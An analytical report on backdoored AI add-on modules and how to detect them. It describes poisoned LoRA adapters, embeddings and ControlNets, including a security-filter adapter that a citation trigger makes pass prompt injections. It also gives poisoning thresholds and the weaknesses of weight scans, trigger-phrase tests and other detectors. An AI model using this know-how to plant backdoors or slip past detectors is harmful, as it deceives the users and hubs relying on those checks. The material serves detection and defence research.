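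### Has anyone found a weight backdoor in the wild?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone other than researchers putting a backdoor in the weights of a shared add-on module. Some articles suggest otherwise. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* warns about models and LoRA adapters with hidden triggers and says the threat has "already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration that used a complete model. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also lists real incidents: malicious payloads on Hugging Face, manipulated prompts, a hijacked software package, and tampering with models in online registries. The last of these involved backdoored models but, as they describe it, no add-on module.

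Backdoored adapters are publicly available, but they are labelled as backdoored. FriendliAI's *Backdoor trigger:pls* offers a LoRA adapter that researchers poisoned to study detection, and its title includes the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also uses backdoors created in the laboratory. It notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters and that users often deploy them after at most a quick check.

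One explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals rarely bother to poison adapters. Time and money can't be the main obstacle, since Chen and colleagues poisoned an adapter in 17 seconds and ProjectDiscovery built its credential-stealing model for less than $50. But a password stealer works the first time someone runs it, whereas a backdoor in an adapter works only if people use the adapter and the trigger turns up. The timdedid models support this explanation. Their publisher wanted to hijack coding agents, which a poisoned adapter can also do, but needed only a few lines of text in a template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that an attacker who poisons a template doesn't need to retrain the model. Attackers have little reason to switch to a harder method while such simple ones still get onto hubs.

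The other explanation is that nobody would have noticed a backdoor in the weights. The investigators in the cases above found suspicious code, readable instructions, stray bytes or strange activity while a file was loading, and a backdoor in the weights produces none of these signs. Malspark's tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive. Liu and Zhang's scan of popular image adapters flagged about 92 that they had assumed to be clean. Most probably were, but any adapter with a real backdoor would have been included in that count.

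I think the first explanation is more likely for backdoors with an obvious effect. If a popular adapter put a brand's logo in nine out of ten pictures whenever the prompt contained a common word, some users would probably complain, and others could repeat the prompt to confirm it. A backdoor that made an agent steal passwords would leave a record of commands and network connections, though an investigator might blame a malicious web page before suspecting the adapter. For an adapter that responds only to a secret phrase, the lack of reports is almost no evidence either way, because ordinary users would never see its effect.

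## Why small modules attract attackers and are hard to inspect

Criminals on model hubs have so far done well enough with password stealers and doctored templates, and they will turn to poisoned modules only if these offer an advantage. Modules cost little to make and publish, and the people who download them have few ways to check them. A small file should be easier to examine thoroughly than a large one, so the modules' size probably doesn't explain why they are hard to check, even though a few megabytes are easy to overlook.

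### What a module offers an attacker

Almost anyone can make and publish a module. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that a programmer using a standard Hugging Face library can turn on LoRA with only two extra commands. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with consumer hardware, and trained their logo and phishing backdoors on fewer than 20 generated pictures. According to Lapid and Dubin, anyone can upload a ControlNet to Hugging Face with little or no verification.

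Honest hobbyists can also make these modules cheaply, so an attacker's file is one among many. Hugging Face hosted more than 1,100 ControlNets in mid-2025. By early 2026, it also hosted hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The whole hub has grown from the two million models covered by *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) to the nearly 3.3 million public repositories in Malspark's scan.

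Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 LoRA adapters a month for Civitai, or about 20 a minute. The figure comes from a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, and counts adapters trained, many of which their owners may never have published. A site can have far fewer adapters to review. Chen and colleagues counted 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Liblib in one month of 2025. One reviewer could look at each of these, at about nine a day, but the count leaves out adapters for every other backbone.

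Lapid and Dubin argue that such volumes make it trivial to slip in a few harmful modules. Getting people to use them is harder. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues analysed 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image generator in late 2024, covering 874 adapters. The 44 most popular accounted for 53.5% of all uses. The median adapter appeared only five times, so a poisoned adapter of typical popularity would reach very few people.

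To do better, an attacker has to compete on what users look at, which Chen and colleagues list as preview images, titles, ratings and download counts. The attacker chooses the images and title and, judging by the counterfeit OpenAI release, can probably inflate the download count too. Chen and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could copy a popular paid adapter and give the copy away. Users would then have a reason to choose the copy over the original, which they don't have when the original is free.

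The backbone passes every check, and its developer's reputation can make the whole system seem safe, even though the adapter may change many of the backbone's layers. If a respected author merges the poisoned adapter into their own and uploads the result, it also reaches people who trust that author but would have avoided the attacker's account.

An attacker who is caught may also have an excuse that the publisher of a password stealer does not. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker could call an unwanted logo a random artefact of image generation. Clean adapters do occasionally draw a Nike logo on sportswear, so moderators might believe this until someone measured how often the logo appeared.

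### When a full model or ordinary malware is the better choice

Full models can reach far more people than most modules. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, which were downloaded more than three billion times between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of two million times each. Chen and colleagues say the most popular LoRA adapters on image sites are often downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, and sometimes millions, but few adapters are that popular.

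*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) divides Hugging Face downloads by how the models were derived from earlier ones. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 21% in the first round of derivation, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, accounts for 5% in the second. These figures may understate the use of LoRA, because an author can merge a trained adapter into the backbone and publish the result as a full model.

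An unknown attacker, however, can't count on a well-known developer's audience. If he published his own full model, it would compete with the official release, and users would have to download several gigabytes. He would have more control over how people run it, though. Nobody would attach the backdoor to an unexpected backbone or load it at 70% strength, which was enough to stop one of the phishing lures in the PoisonLoRA tests.

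A poisoned image adapter makes most sense for an attacker who wants certain pictures to appear, such as an advertiser, a propagandist or a person trying to embarrass an online service. An attacker who wants passwords can use ordinary malware.

Poisoned adapters for language-model agents are a more direct alternative to malware. For now, doctoring a template is an easier way to hijack an agent, but if hubs get better at catching harmful code and templates, attackers will have more reason to put malicious behaviour in an adapter's weights.

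### How little room a backdoor needs

A textual inversion embedding is the smallest of the common modules. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the vector for one word has 768 numbers, which take up 3,072 bytes at four bytes each. If small size prevented backdoors, embeddings would be the modules least likely to carry one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, put a backdoor into such a vector for a protective purpose. Suppose someone publishes an embedding of the Eiffel Tower and does not want people to use it for fake news pictures of the tower on fire. Wu and colleagues trained the embedding to draw the tower normally, but to produce a red teapot when the prompt also contained "on fire". (They give the size of an embedding as 1,280 numbers and 8 KB, although the text encoder they name uses 768 numbers per word. Either way, it is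 a few kilobytes.)

The researchers tested four combinations of subject and forbidden word, and people judged whether the pictures showed the forbidden content. It was absent from 99% to 100% of the pictures made with backdoored embeddings, compared with 2% to 23% of those made with ordinary embeddings. On prompts without the forbidden word, the backdoored embeddings produced pictures that resembled the intended subject slightly less than the ordinary ones did, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. A user without a clean copy for comparison would be unlikely to notice the difference.

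The same method could hide something harmful behind an ordinary word, and it might be hard for the victim to remove. Wu and colleagues tested whether a user could defeat the censorship by adding random noise to the embedding's vector. At best, this brought back the forbidden content in about 7% of the pictures, and stronger noise ruined the embedding.

The vector's small size did limit how much it could hold. When Wu and colleagues gave one embedding three forbidden words, each with its own replacement picture, the censorship still worked 99% of the time, but the replacements began to blend. An alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the red teapot. Wu and colleagues conclude a single vector can carry only a short list of such words and recommend several vectors for a longer one.

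In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) taught Stable Diffusion to respond to a phrase about a car or a fridge with a particular unrelated object, such as one specific dog. They needed four to six pictures of the object. They compared textual inversion, which makes a tiny change, with DreamBooth, which makes a large one by retraining the denoising network itself.

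| | Textual inversion (new vector) | DreamBooth (retrained network) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ten combinations | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| Ordinary prompts that still gave the right object, averages for seven objects | 99–100% | 6–43% |

An unpoisoned model drew the right object 94% to 100% of the time. The small change worked more reliably. It was also much harder to notice, because the new vector has no effect unless its phrase is in the prompt. DreamBooth altered weights that the model uses for every picture, and it often spoiled the ordinary ones. More careful retraining might have done less damage.

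The textual inversion attack would be awkward to carry out with an embedding file alone, because people who download an embedding normally know its word and have to type it to use the embedding. To take over an everyday phrase such as "beautiful car", the attacker has to add the phrase as a new word in the text encoder's dictionary. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the whole altered model, and say defenders would struggle to find the new entry among tens of thousands of others. But if the model is built on a public release, comparing its dictionary with the official one would immediately reveal the addition.

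Later work on LoRA adapters also found that size matters up to a point. When Chen and colleagues raised the rank of their poisoned adapters from 4 to 32, which gave them eight times as many numbers, the phishing address went from almost never appearing to appearing more than 95% of the time. Yet even a rank-4 adapter for a single 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 10,240 numbers, over 13 times as many as an embedding. The difference probably lies in what the module has to teach the model. Stable Diffusion can already draw a teapot, so an embedding only has to direct it to do so, but a made-up web address was not in its training data, and it must learn to write the address legibly.

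### Why reading the numbers does not help

An inspector could read all 768 numbers of an embedding, which would fill two or three printed pages, and still not know about the teapot. No single number stands for "on fire", and the vector does not produce a teapot by itself. The teapot appears when the text encoder combines the vector with the rest of the prompt and the denoising network turns the result into a picture. The inspector therefore has to run the backbone to see what the embedding does. The same is true of a LoRA adapter or a ControlNet, and a full model's weights are no more readable.

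Unusual numbers in an adapter are not good evidence of a backdoor, and a hub that rejected every odd file would mostly be rejecting careless work. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected user-made adapters for one version of Llama and had to discard some whose matrices did not fit the stated backbone, and others with abnormally large or undefined values. The paper treats these as ordinary practical problems.

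Publishers' descriptions seldom supply the missing information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which training datasets were disclosed for only 14% and licences specified for 32%. These figures cover models of all kinds, so they do not show that modules are documented worse than full models. There is also little direct evidence that reviewers neglect files because they are small. According to Chen and colleagues, Civitai and Liblib lack tools to scan weights for malicious behaviour, so this check is missing for large and small adapters alike.

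### What 500 clean pictures prove

Since the weights are unreadable, the obvious alternative is to try the module and look at what comes out. Suppose that a share p of the pictures from ordinary prompts contains something bad. The chance that n independent test pictures are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees 500 clean pictures can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of pictures from such prompts are bad. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean pictures.

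The calculation assumes a new prompt for every picture. Testers often save effort by making several pictures from each prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with ten pictures for each of 50 captions. That gives 500 pictures but only 50 chances for a trigger word to appear. For a backdoor that depends on the prompt's wording, the limit is therefore closer to 6% than to 0.6%.

A test of 500 different prompts can miss a common-word trigger. If people use the word "harbour" in one prompt out of 2,000, and the backdoor works 95% of the time, the logo will appear in 0.0475% of ordinary pictures. The test then has only a 21% chance of producing the logo at least once. But if 10,000 users each make 100 pictures with the adapter, the logo will appear about 475 times.

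The test provides no useful limit for a secret trigger. A random string of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, and ordinary users will almost never type the right one. A million clean pictures are therefore about as likely from an adapter that responds to the string every time as from a clean adapter.

A tester could instead try the possible triggers one by one. Huang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to try them all, which is true of phrases but less so of single words. At one picture a second, trying every entry in a 50,000-entry dictionary would take about 14 hours, while trying every ordered pair would take 79 years. The single-word search is practical for a popular adapter if the tester can recognise the bad output when it appears.

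### Why combinations multiply the work

A module does nothing without a backbone, so a test result applies to the combination of module and backbone that the tester ran. Users can also load several adapters at once, and 20 adapters give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples.

On Alibaba's service, a request took an average of 39 seconds with one adapter, 40 with two and 45 with three. At those speeds, testing each of the 1,350 combinations with 500 requests on just one backbone and at one strength setting would take one machine about 344 days.

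These numbers matter because a combination can be worse than its parts. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that two adapters that each seem safe alone can make a language model comply with harmful requests when a user loads them together. A hub can check 10,000 adapters one at a time, but covering every pair would mean checking about 50 million combinations.

People use very few of the possible combinations. In the Alibaba data, 22.3% of the records involved an adapter and only 1.6% involved more than one. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that only 36 of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 most popular adapters ever occurred. They also found that in 85.8% of the requests with several adapters, every pair had appeared together repeatedly. Most adapters (78.7%) were used with a single backbone, which also limits the combinations of adapter and backbone.

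A service that keeps such records could test the combinations its customers use. But the data cover one company over less than a month, and home users may mix adapters more freely. An attacker can also recommend a pair on the download page, so people who follow that advice are not protected just because the combination is rare. If a backdoor is contained in one adapter, though, the tester does not need to try every pair. Running the adapter alone on its intended backbone is a better test because merging tends to weaken the backdoor.

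### What is easier with a separate module

Having the module in its own file also helps users inspect it. If a logo appears in a picture, the user can switch the adapter off and regenerate the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. One comparison doesn't prove that the adapter added the logo, because the adapter changes other details too. But if the logo appears in nine out of ten pictures with the adapter and almost never without it, the adapter is the cause, and the user can delete it and keep the backbone.

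A user who stacks separate adapters can remove one at a time and keep the rest. A fully retrained model doesn't allow this, because subtracting the original weights gives only the combined effect of all the changes, and undoing it would remove the useful ones too.

A LoRA adapter is also cheap to take apart mathematically. A standard method called singular value decomposition rewrites its update as a sum of independent components:

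BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each component, v is the input pattern the layer responds to, u is the direction in which its output changes, and σ is the strength of the response. The inspector can compute the sixteen components of a rank-16 adapter from its two thin matrices without building the full matrix. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, this takes on the order of 2,560 × 16² ≈ 655,000 operations, about 3,200 times fewer than the 1,280³ ≈ 2.1 billion needed when working from the full matrix.

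The components have no labels, and one of them may mix the advertised style with a backdoor. Still, an inspector has only sixteen to compare with those of other adapters, while a retrained matrix can have 1,280. For a ControlNet, subtracting the backbone's encoder weights from the module's own shows what training changed, but nothing limits the difference to a few components.

Small size makes inspection harder only indirectly. Small modules take few resources to make, so there are too many for anyone to examine each one closely. The number of possible combinations comes from modularity and would be just as large if every adapter were ten times bigger. Unreadable weights are a problem in neural networks of any size, and a full model has far more of them. Of these obstacles, a hub can do most about the lack of review, because a small number of adapters account for much of the use. On Alibaba's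 service, closely reviewing 44 adapters would have covered more than half of all adapter use.

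## Experiments in detecting poisoned modules

A program may find statistical differences between poisoned and clean modules even though a person can't spot a backdoor by looking at the weights. Researchers have looked for these differences in the weights, in a module's responses to test inputs, and in the inputs and outputs of systems in daily use. A weight scan takes seconds, so it suits a hub with many files. Testing behaviour takes more computation because it requires running the backbone. Checks during use protect people only after they have installed the module.

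Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint from May 2026, reports results for weight scans and behavioural tests on the same language-model adapters, so the two methods can be compared directly.

### How much poison a security filter needed

Lelle chose an adapter that turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small language model, into a security filter. The filter labels each incoming prompt "injection" if it tries to hijack an AI system and "benign" otherwise. The poisoned version works normally unless a prompt opens with a citation of a certain internet standard. It labels any such prompt benign, so anyone who knows the citation can get past the filter.

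Each adapter was trained on the same 546 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones. Lelle measured attack success on 60 injection prompts, each preceded by the citation. With ten or fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor almost never worked. The table gives averages over three training runs for some of the larger numbers of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | As a share of the clean examples | Average attack success | Standard deviation between runs |
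|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 3.7% | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 4.0% | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 4.4% | 94% | 6 points |

Lelle puts the threshold for a reliable backdoor at 23 examples, or 4.2%. The paper's list of contributions gives 4.2% for 25 examples, which would be 4.6%. Average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout this range, so a user who ran the standard test set would see nothing wrong.

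The three runs used different random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. Results varied widely at around 20 to 22 examples, and Lelle concludes that it matters which examples the attacker poisons. But the seed also determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Two adapters made with the same recipe can therefore differ a great deal, which fits the erratic ControlNet results.

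The 4.2% is not a general safety limit either. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15 poisoned examples gave 96% success, and five gave between 3% and 58% depending on the seed. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples produced two strong backdoors and one that worked about 30% of the time. With 25 examples on the small Qwen model, success rose from 53% at adapter rank 8 to 100% at ranks 16 and 32.

### Phrases close to the trigger also work

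Lelle's most useful finding for defenders is that a phrase similar to the trigger may be enough to expose a backdoor. A tester would have little hope of guessing the exact phrase. The trigger began with "per" and cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle replaced it with other opening phrases and measured how often the filter still let injections through.

| Opening phrase | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B, the two strong backdoors |
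|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| Other technical standards, with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Laws and regulations | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

Each of these adapters had 25 poisoned examples in its training data. Qwen had learned to respond to "RFC", and the rest of the citation hardly affected the result. Llama had learned to respond to "per". Phrases that began with those three letters triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. One nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory" triggered it at least 85% of the time, because Llama's first token for that word is "per".

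Under Liu and Zhang's rough formula for LoRA adapters, a word whose vector resembles the trigger's produces part of the same reaction, which is one reason to expect such near misses. The formula does not predict which word in a phrase will matter most, and Lelle has no explanation for why Qwen and Llama differ. A tester therefore can't assume that a list of phrases prepared for Qwen will work as well on another backbone.

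Similarly, Microsoft researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor in complete language models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

Weak backdoors are harder to detect without the exact trigger. With 20 poisoned examples on Qwen, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations only 26%. Lelle also trained three adapters with an unrelated trigger phrase. They reacted to close variants of it but almost never to other phrases on the list.

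### Testing an adapter with trial phrases

Lelle turned this finding into a detector. The tester puts each of 21 trial phrases in front of the injection prompts and records the share r that the filter lets through. Two numbers summarise the results:

gap = highest r − average r

average = the mean of r over all the phrases

A large gap between the highest and average r means that a few phrases have an unusually strong effect, while a high average means that many phrases do. On one clean adapter, the highest r was 2% and the average was close to zero. On an adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the highest was 100% and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 points.

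To set the alarm thresholds, Lelle used four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each.

| Trial phrases | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed, five other RFC citations kept | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The middle row is the most encouraging because the tester did not have the trigger. Every adapter that went undetected in the last row was trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, so its backdoor was relatively weak.

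The thresholds also correctly classified every adapter Lelle tried on two other backbones: six poisoned and one clean on the larger Qwen model, and three poisoned and one clean on Llama.

The abstract's claim of "zero false positives" rests on much less evidence. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of the four could exceed it. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, zero alarms from four adapters would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%. A clean adapter from the experiment with the other trigger had a gap of 3.1 points, above the threshold of 2.5, so the gap rule would have flagged it, though the average rule would have passed it.

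With 60 test prompts, each mistake adds 1.7 points to r, so two mistakes on the same phrase can push r over the threshold and cause a false alarm like that one. The later experiment also used 45 trial phrases, which made a false alarm by chance more likely. A larger set of injection prompts would make the score vary less by chance.

When the tester's list contained nothing close to the other trigger, the gaps for the three poisoned adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the clean one, so the gap did not separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one. Two of the three poisoned adapters were flagged by their average, and the last was right at the threshold.

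This detector may also be harder to apply to other kinds of modules. It counts the one dangerous error that a filter with two possible answers can make. For an image-generation adapter or a coding assistant, the tester would have to decide what counts as a bad response without knowing whether the attacker wanted to insert a logo, produce an insult or steal a password.

Some programs search for the trigger instead of relying on a prepared list. Lelle adapted Neural Cleanse, which was originally used to find triggers in image classifiers, and tested it on three poisoned adapters and three clean ones. The program tried 64 random six-token openings, kept changing the promising ones, and scored how strongly each pushed the filter towards "benign". This separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. Lelle calls the poisoned adapters fully effective, but each was trained on 15 poisoned examples,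 a number that gave only 31% success in the main experiment. With only six adapters tested, the result is mainly a reason to run a larger trial.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches a model's memorised text for backdoor triggers, because backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out conspicuous fragments, and measures whether each fragment concentrates the model's attention and makes its answers unusually predictable. It then ranks the likely triggers.

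The Hacker News reports that the scanner needs no extra training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. A backdoor that produces different insecure code each time would be harder to find. Microsoft designed the scanner for complete models. Someone with a suspect adapter could attach it to its backbone and scan the combination, though adapters may memorise less of their training text than complete models do.

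Testing a model too early can also miss a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in the backbone of an image classifier that stays inactive until someone customises the model.

### Scanning the weights

A weight scan needs no trial phrases because it never runs the model. For each matrix that an adapter changes, Lelle's scan computes the size of the change:

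s = ‖BA‖_F / √(number of rows × number of columns)

‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in BA, so s is a kind of average change per weight. Each adapter for Qwen 1.5B changes 196 matrices. The most successful statistic was the standard deviation of the 196 values of s, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

All 30 poisoned adapters, including those that the trial phrases had missed, scored higher than all four clean ones. The scan took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

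The separation was very thin, though. In units of 0.0001, the clean adapters scored 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones 1.062 to 1.119, so the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean score. Lelle describes this margin as about ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but by these figures it is about a third of that spread.

The results also cast doubt on whether the statistic detects the backdoor itself. Two more adapters, trained with five and ten poisoned examples, had backdoors that almost never worked, yet they scored 1.101 and 1.113. Adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked most of the time, averaged 1.085. The scan may be responding to contradictory training examples, whether or not the adapter learned a backdoor from them. If so, a few wrong labels in an honest author's training data could set it off.

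The scan failed on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the random seed changed the weights more than the poison did. It scored a randomly chosen poisoned adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones.

On Llama, the statistic that had worked best on the small Qwen model did no better than guessing, but four others perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning still has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the three poisoned adapters the three highest scores. One such result among 19 statistics would be unsurprising. Getting four by luck would be unusual if the statistics were independent, but several of them measure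 nearly the same thing.

Even for a single backbone, the threshold depends on the rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and keep a separate threshold for each rank, but it can't do this for the dataset the adapter's author used. Lelle also did not vary the task or the length of training. Adapters on a hub differ in all these ways, and any of these differences could easily move the score by more than 1%.

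*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scan of 500 adapters based on the idea that a backdoor leaves a trace in an adapter's singular values, the strengths of the separate components that make up BA. The scan measures how far a few components dominate, how evenly the strengths are spread, and what shape their distribution has. In Lelle's adapters, measures of such dominance performed close to chance. The two results need not contradict each other, since one kind of poisoning may add a dominant component and another may slightly enlarge many components. But a hub that used only one of these statistics could miss poisoning that leaves a different trace.

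Some backdoors leave noticeable traces in a model's weights. Help Net Security reports that advanced AI agents could find the neurons edited in the Lazarus attack when Microsoft's researchers asked them to, but that reliable detection required the original weights for comparison. Benign fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places.

A LoRA adapter's file already contains the difference from the backbone, so half of this comparison is done. The inspector still lacks a clean version of the adapter, which would show how much of that difference the advertised task required.

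Lelle also used a clean adapter to find which parts of the model the backdoor depends on. The method runs a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaces the outputs of selected layers with those produced with the clean adapter on the same prompts. Replacing part of the feed-forward computation in layers 18 to 21 cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing the attention values in any group of four layers left it at 47% or higher. This supports the LoRATK finding that backdoors are mainly in feed-forward layers, but the result comes from one pair of adapters, and the method requires the trigger.

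### Searching for triggers in image models

A well-known approach for image models is *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the suspect model to an input that would set off a backdoor. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to attacks such as BadDiffusion, in which the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the random noise from which generation starts.

Such a backdoor has to carry the pattern's influence from one denoising step to the next, or it would disappear before the picture was finished. Elijah searches for a pattern τ that behaves this way at the first step. In simplified form, it minimises

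‖ average over ε of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − λτ ‖

where ε is random noise, T the highest noise level, ε_θ the network's noise estimate and λ a fixed number. Averaging over many samples of noise cancels most of the random part and leaves the effect of τ. The program then generates pictures from noise with the recovered pattern added. If they come out nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor, because different noise should give different pictures. An and colleagues report close to 100% detection accuracy on hundreds of models.

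*TERD*, by Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), also recovers the pattern, starting with a rough estimate and refining it over several denoising steps. It then compares noise containing the pattern with ordinary random noise, and flags the model if the two distributions differ enough. It can also check a single noise input for the pattern before generation starts. Mo and colleagues report that it correctly identified every poisoned and every clean model in their tests. Han, Zhao and colleagues reported in *UIBDiffusion* (2025) that a newer attack could evade both detectors.

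These methods search the starting noise for a pattern, so they are unlikely to detect the attacks on add-on modules. The poisoned ControlNet's trigger is in the conditioning map and PoisonLoRA's is in the prompt, while the user's own program draws the noise. Someone could try to invert a trigger in the map or the prompt instead, but a map has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and a prompt consists of separate words that a program can't adjust in small steps.

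*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences under common conditions. It covers nine attacks, four defences and two tools for visualising what a backdoor does inside a model, but none of the attacks involves a poisoned ControlNet. It groups backdoors by their aim, because replacing a whole picture, changing its style and inserting a small object require different measurements.

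Liu and Zhang's scanner for image LoRA adapters has at least been tested on separately trained files. No one seems to have published a test of any detector on a poisoned ControlNet, although a visual check of the input would make the most sense for this type of module.

### Screening conditioning images during use

*DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, ICCV 2025) screens the images that users supply to guide a diffusion model. It checks for triggers and for adversarial images, which contain small distortions that mislead even a clean model. The defender has access to the model but doesn't know the trigger.

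The method relies on the fact that the program can estimate the finished picture long before it is finished. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

Early in generation, ᾱ_t is small, so dividing by its square root magnifies any disturbance in the noise estimate, by a factor of about five at step 800 of 1,000. Yu and colleagues also found that the disturbances from an adversarial image point in much the same direction from step to step, so they add up, while random disturbances of the same size mostly cancel out.

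DADet starts several generations from different noise with the same conditioning image c, stops them early and computes an estimate x̂ for each. It then calculates

D = the sum of ‖x̂ᵢ − c‖² over all the estimates, divided by the number of values in an image

H = the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of estimates

and raises an alarm if D × H is above a threshold. D is large when the pictures don't resemble the image that should guide them, and H is large when they resemble one another too closely. A trigger that always produces the same unrelated picture should raise both.

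Yu and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, which combines the share of bad inputs that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For backdoors, they tested on two standard image collections and report a score of 99% in the abstract and 98% in the introduction. For adversarial images, the score was above 97% when the model made variations of a picture and above 84% when it filled in a missing part.

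In those two tasks, a normal result looks like the conditioning image, but a ControlNet's normal output does not. A colour photograph of a face differs greatly, pixel by pixel, from white lines on a black background, so D would be high for clean maps too. A defender could trace the edges of the generated picture and compare them with the map, though the early estimates may be too blurry for this. H looks more promising because Lapid and Dubin's trigger produced nearly the same picture each time, while an ordinary edge map lets colours and textures vary. A service could generate two or three pictures from a suspicious map and check whether they are almost identical, but nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

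Lelle tested STRIP, a check on text inputs, and found that its usual rule ranked all three clean adapters as more suspicious than all three poisoned ones. STRIP adds harmless text to an incoming prompt and checks whether the answer changes. It normally treats a steady answer as suspicious, because the trigger should override whatever else the prompt contains. In Lelle's test, however, the clean adapters kept answering "injection" with confidence, while the poisoned ones' answers shifted between following the trigger and following the added text.

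### What a 1% false-alarm rate means on a hub

*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report on the Malspark scan, gives five malicious repositories among 3.27 million. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean repositories would raise about 32,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 6,500 would be correct.

The harm in these five repositories was outside the weights, so they can't be used to estimate how common weight backdoors are. But the arithmetic is similar for any rare problem. If there were 500 poisoned repositories instead of five, about 98.5% of the alarms would still be false.

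Existing scanners have not reached a false-alarm rate of 1%. Liu and Zhang's scanner flagged about 11% of the public adapters they assumed to be clean. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is below 1%, a researcher would need to test it on about 300 clean adapters without a single false alarm, and Lelle had only four.

A second test helps a lot, but the result depends on how the hub combines the two. The table shows the results if each test catches 90% of bad repositories and flags 1% of clean ones, and if their errors are independent.

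| When the hub raises an alarm | Clean repositories flagged | Bad ones caught, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| The weight scan flags the file | 32,700 | 4.5 |
| Either test flags it | 65,100 | 4.95 |
| Both tests flag it | 327 | 4.05 |

Lelle's combined detector raises an alarm if either test does. This suits someone checking one adapter who would rather reject a good file than install a bad one. On a hub, it would double the false alarms. Requiring both tests to raise an alarm reduces the false alarms to a number that people could review, but lets some bad files through.

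The stricter rule also saves computing time, because the hub runs the second test only on files that failed the first. If a behavioural test took ten minutes on one graphics processor, testing all 3.27 million repositories would take 62 years of processor time. Testing only the 32,705 flagged ones would take 227 days, or just over two days on a hundred processors.

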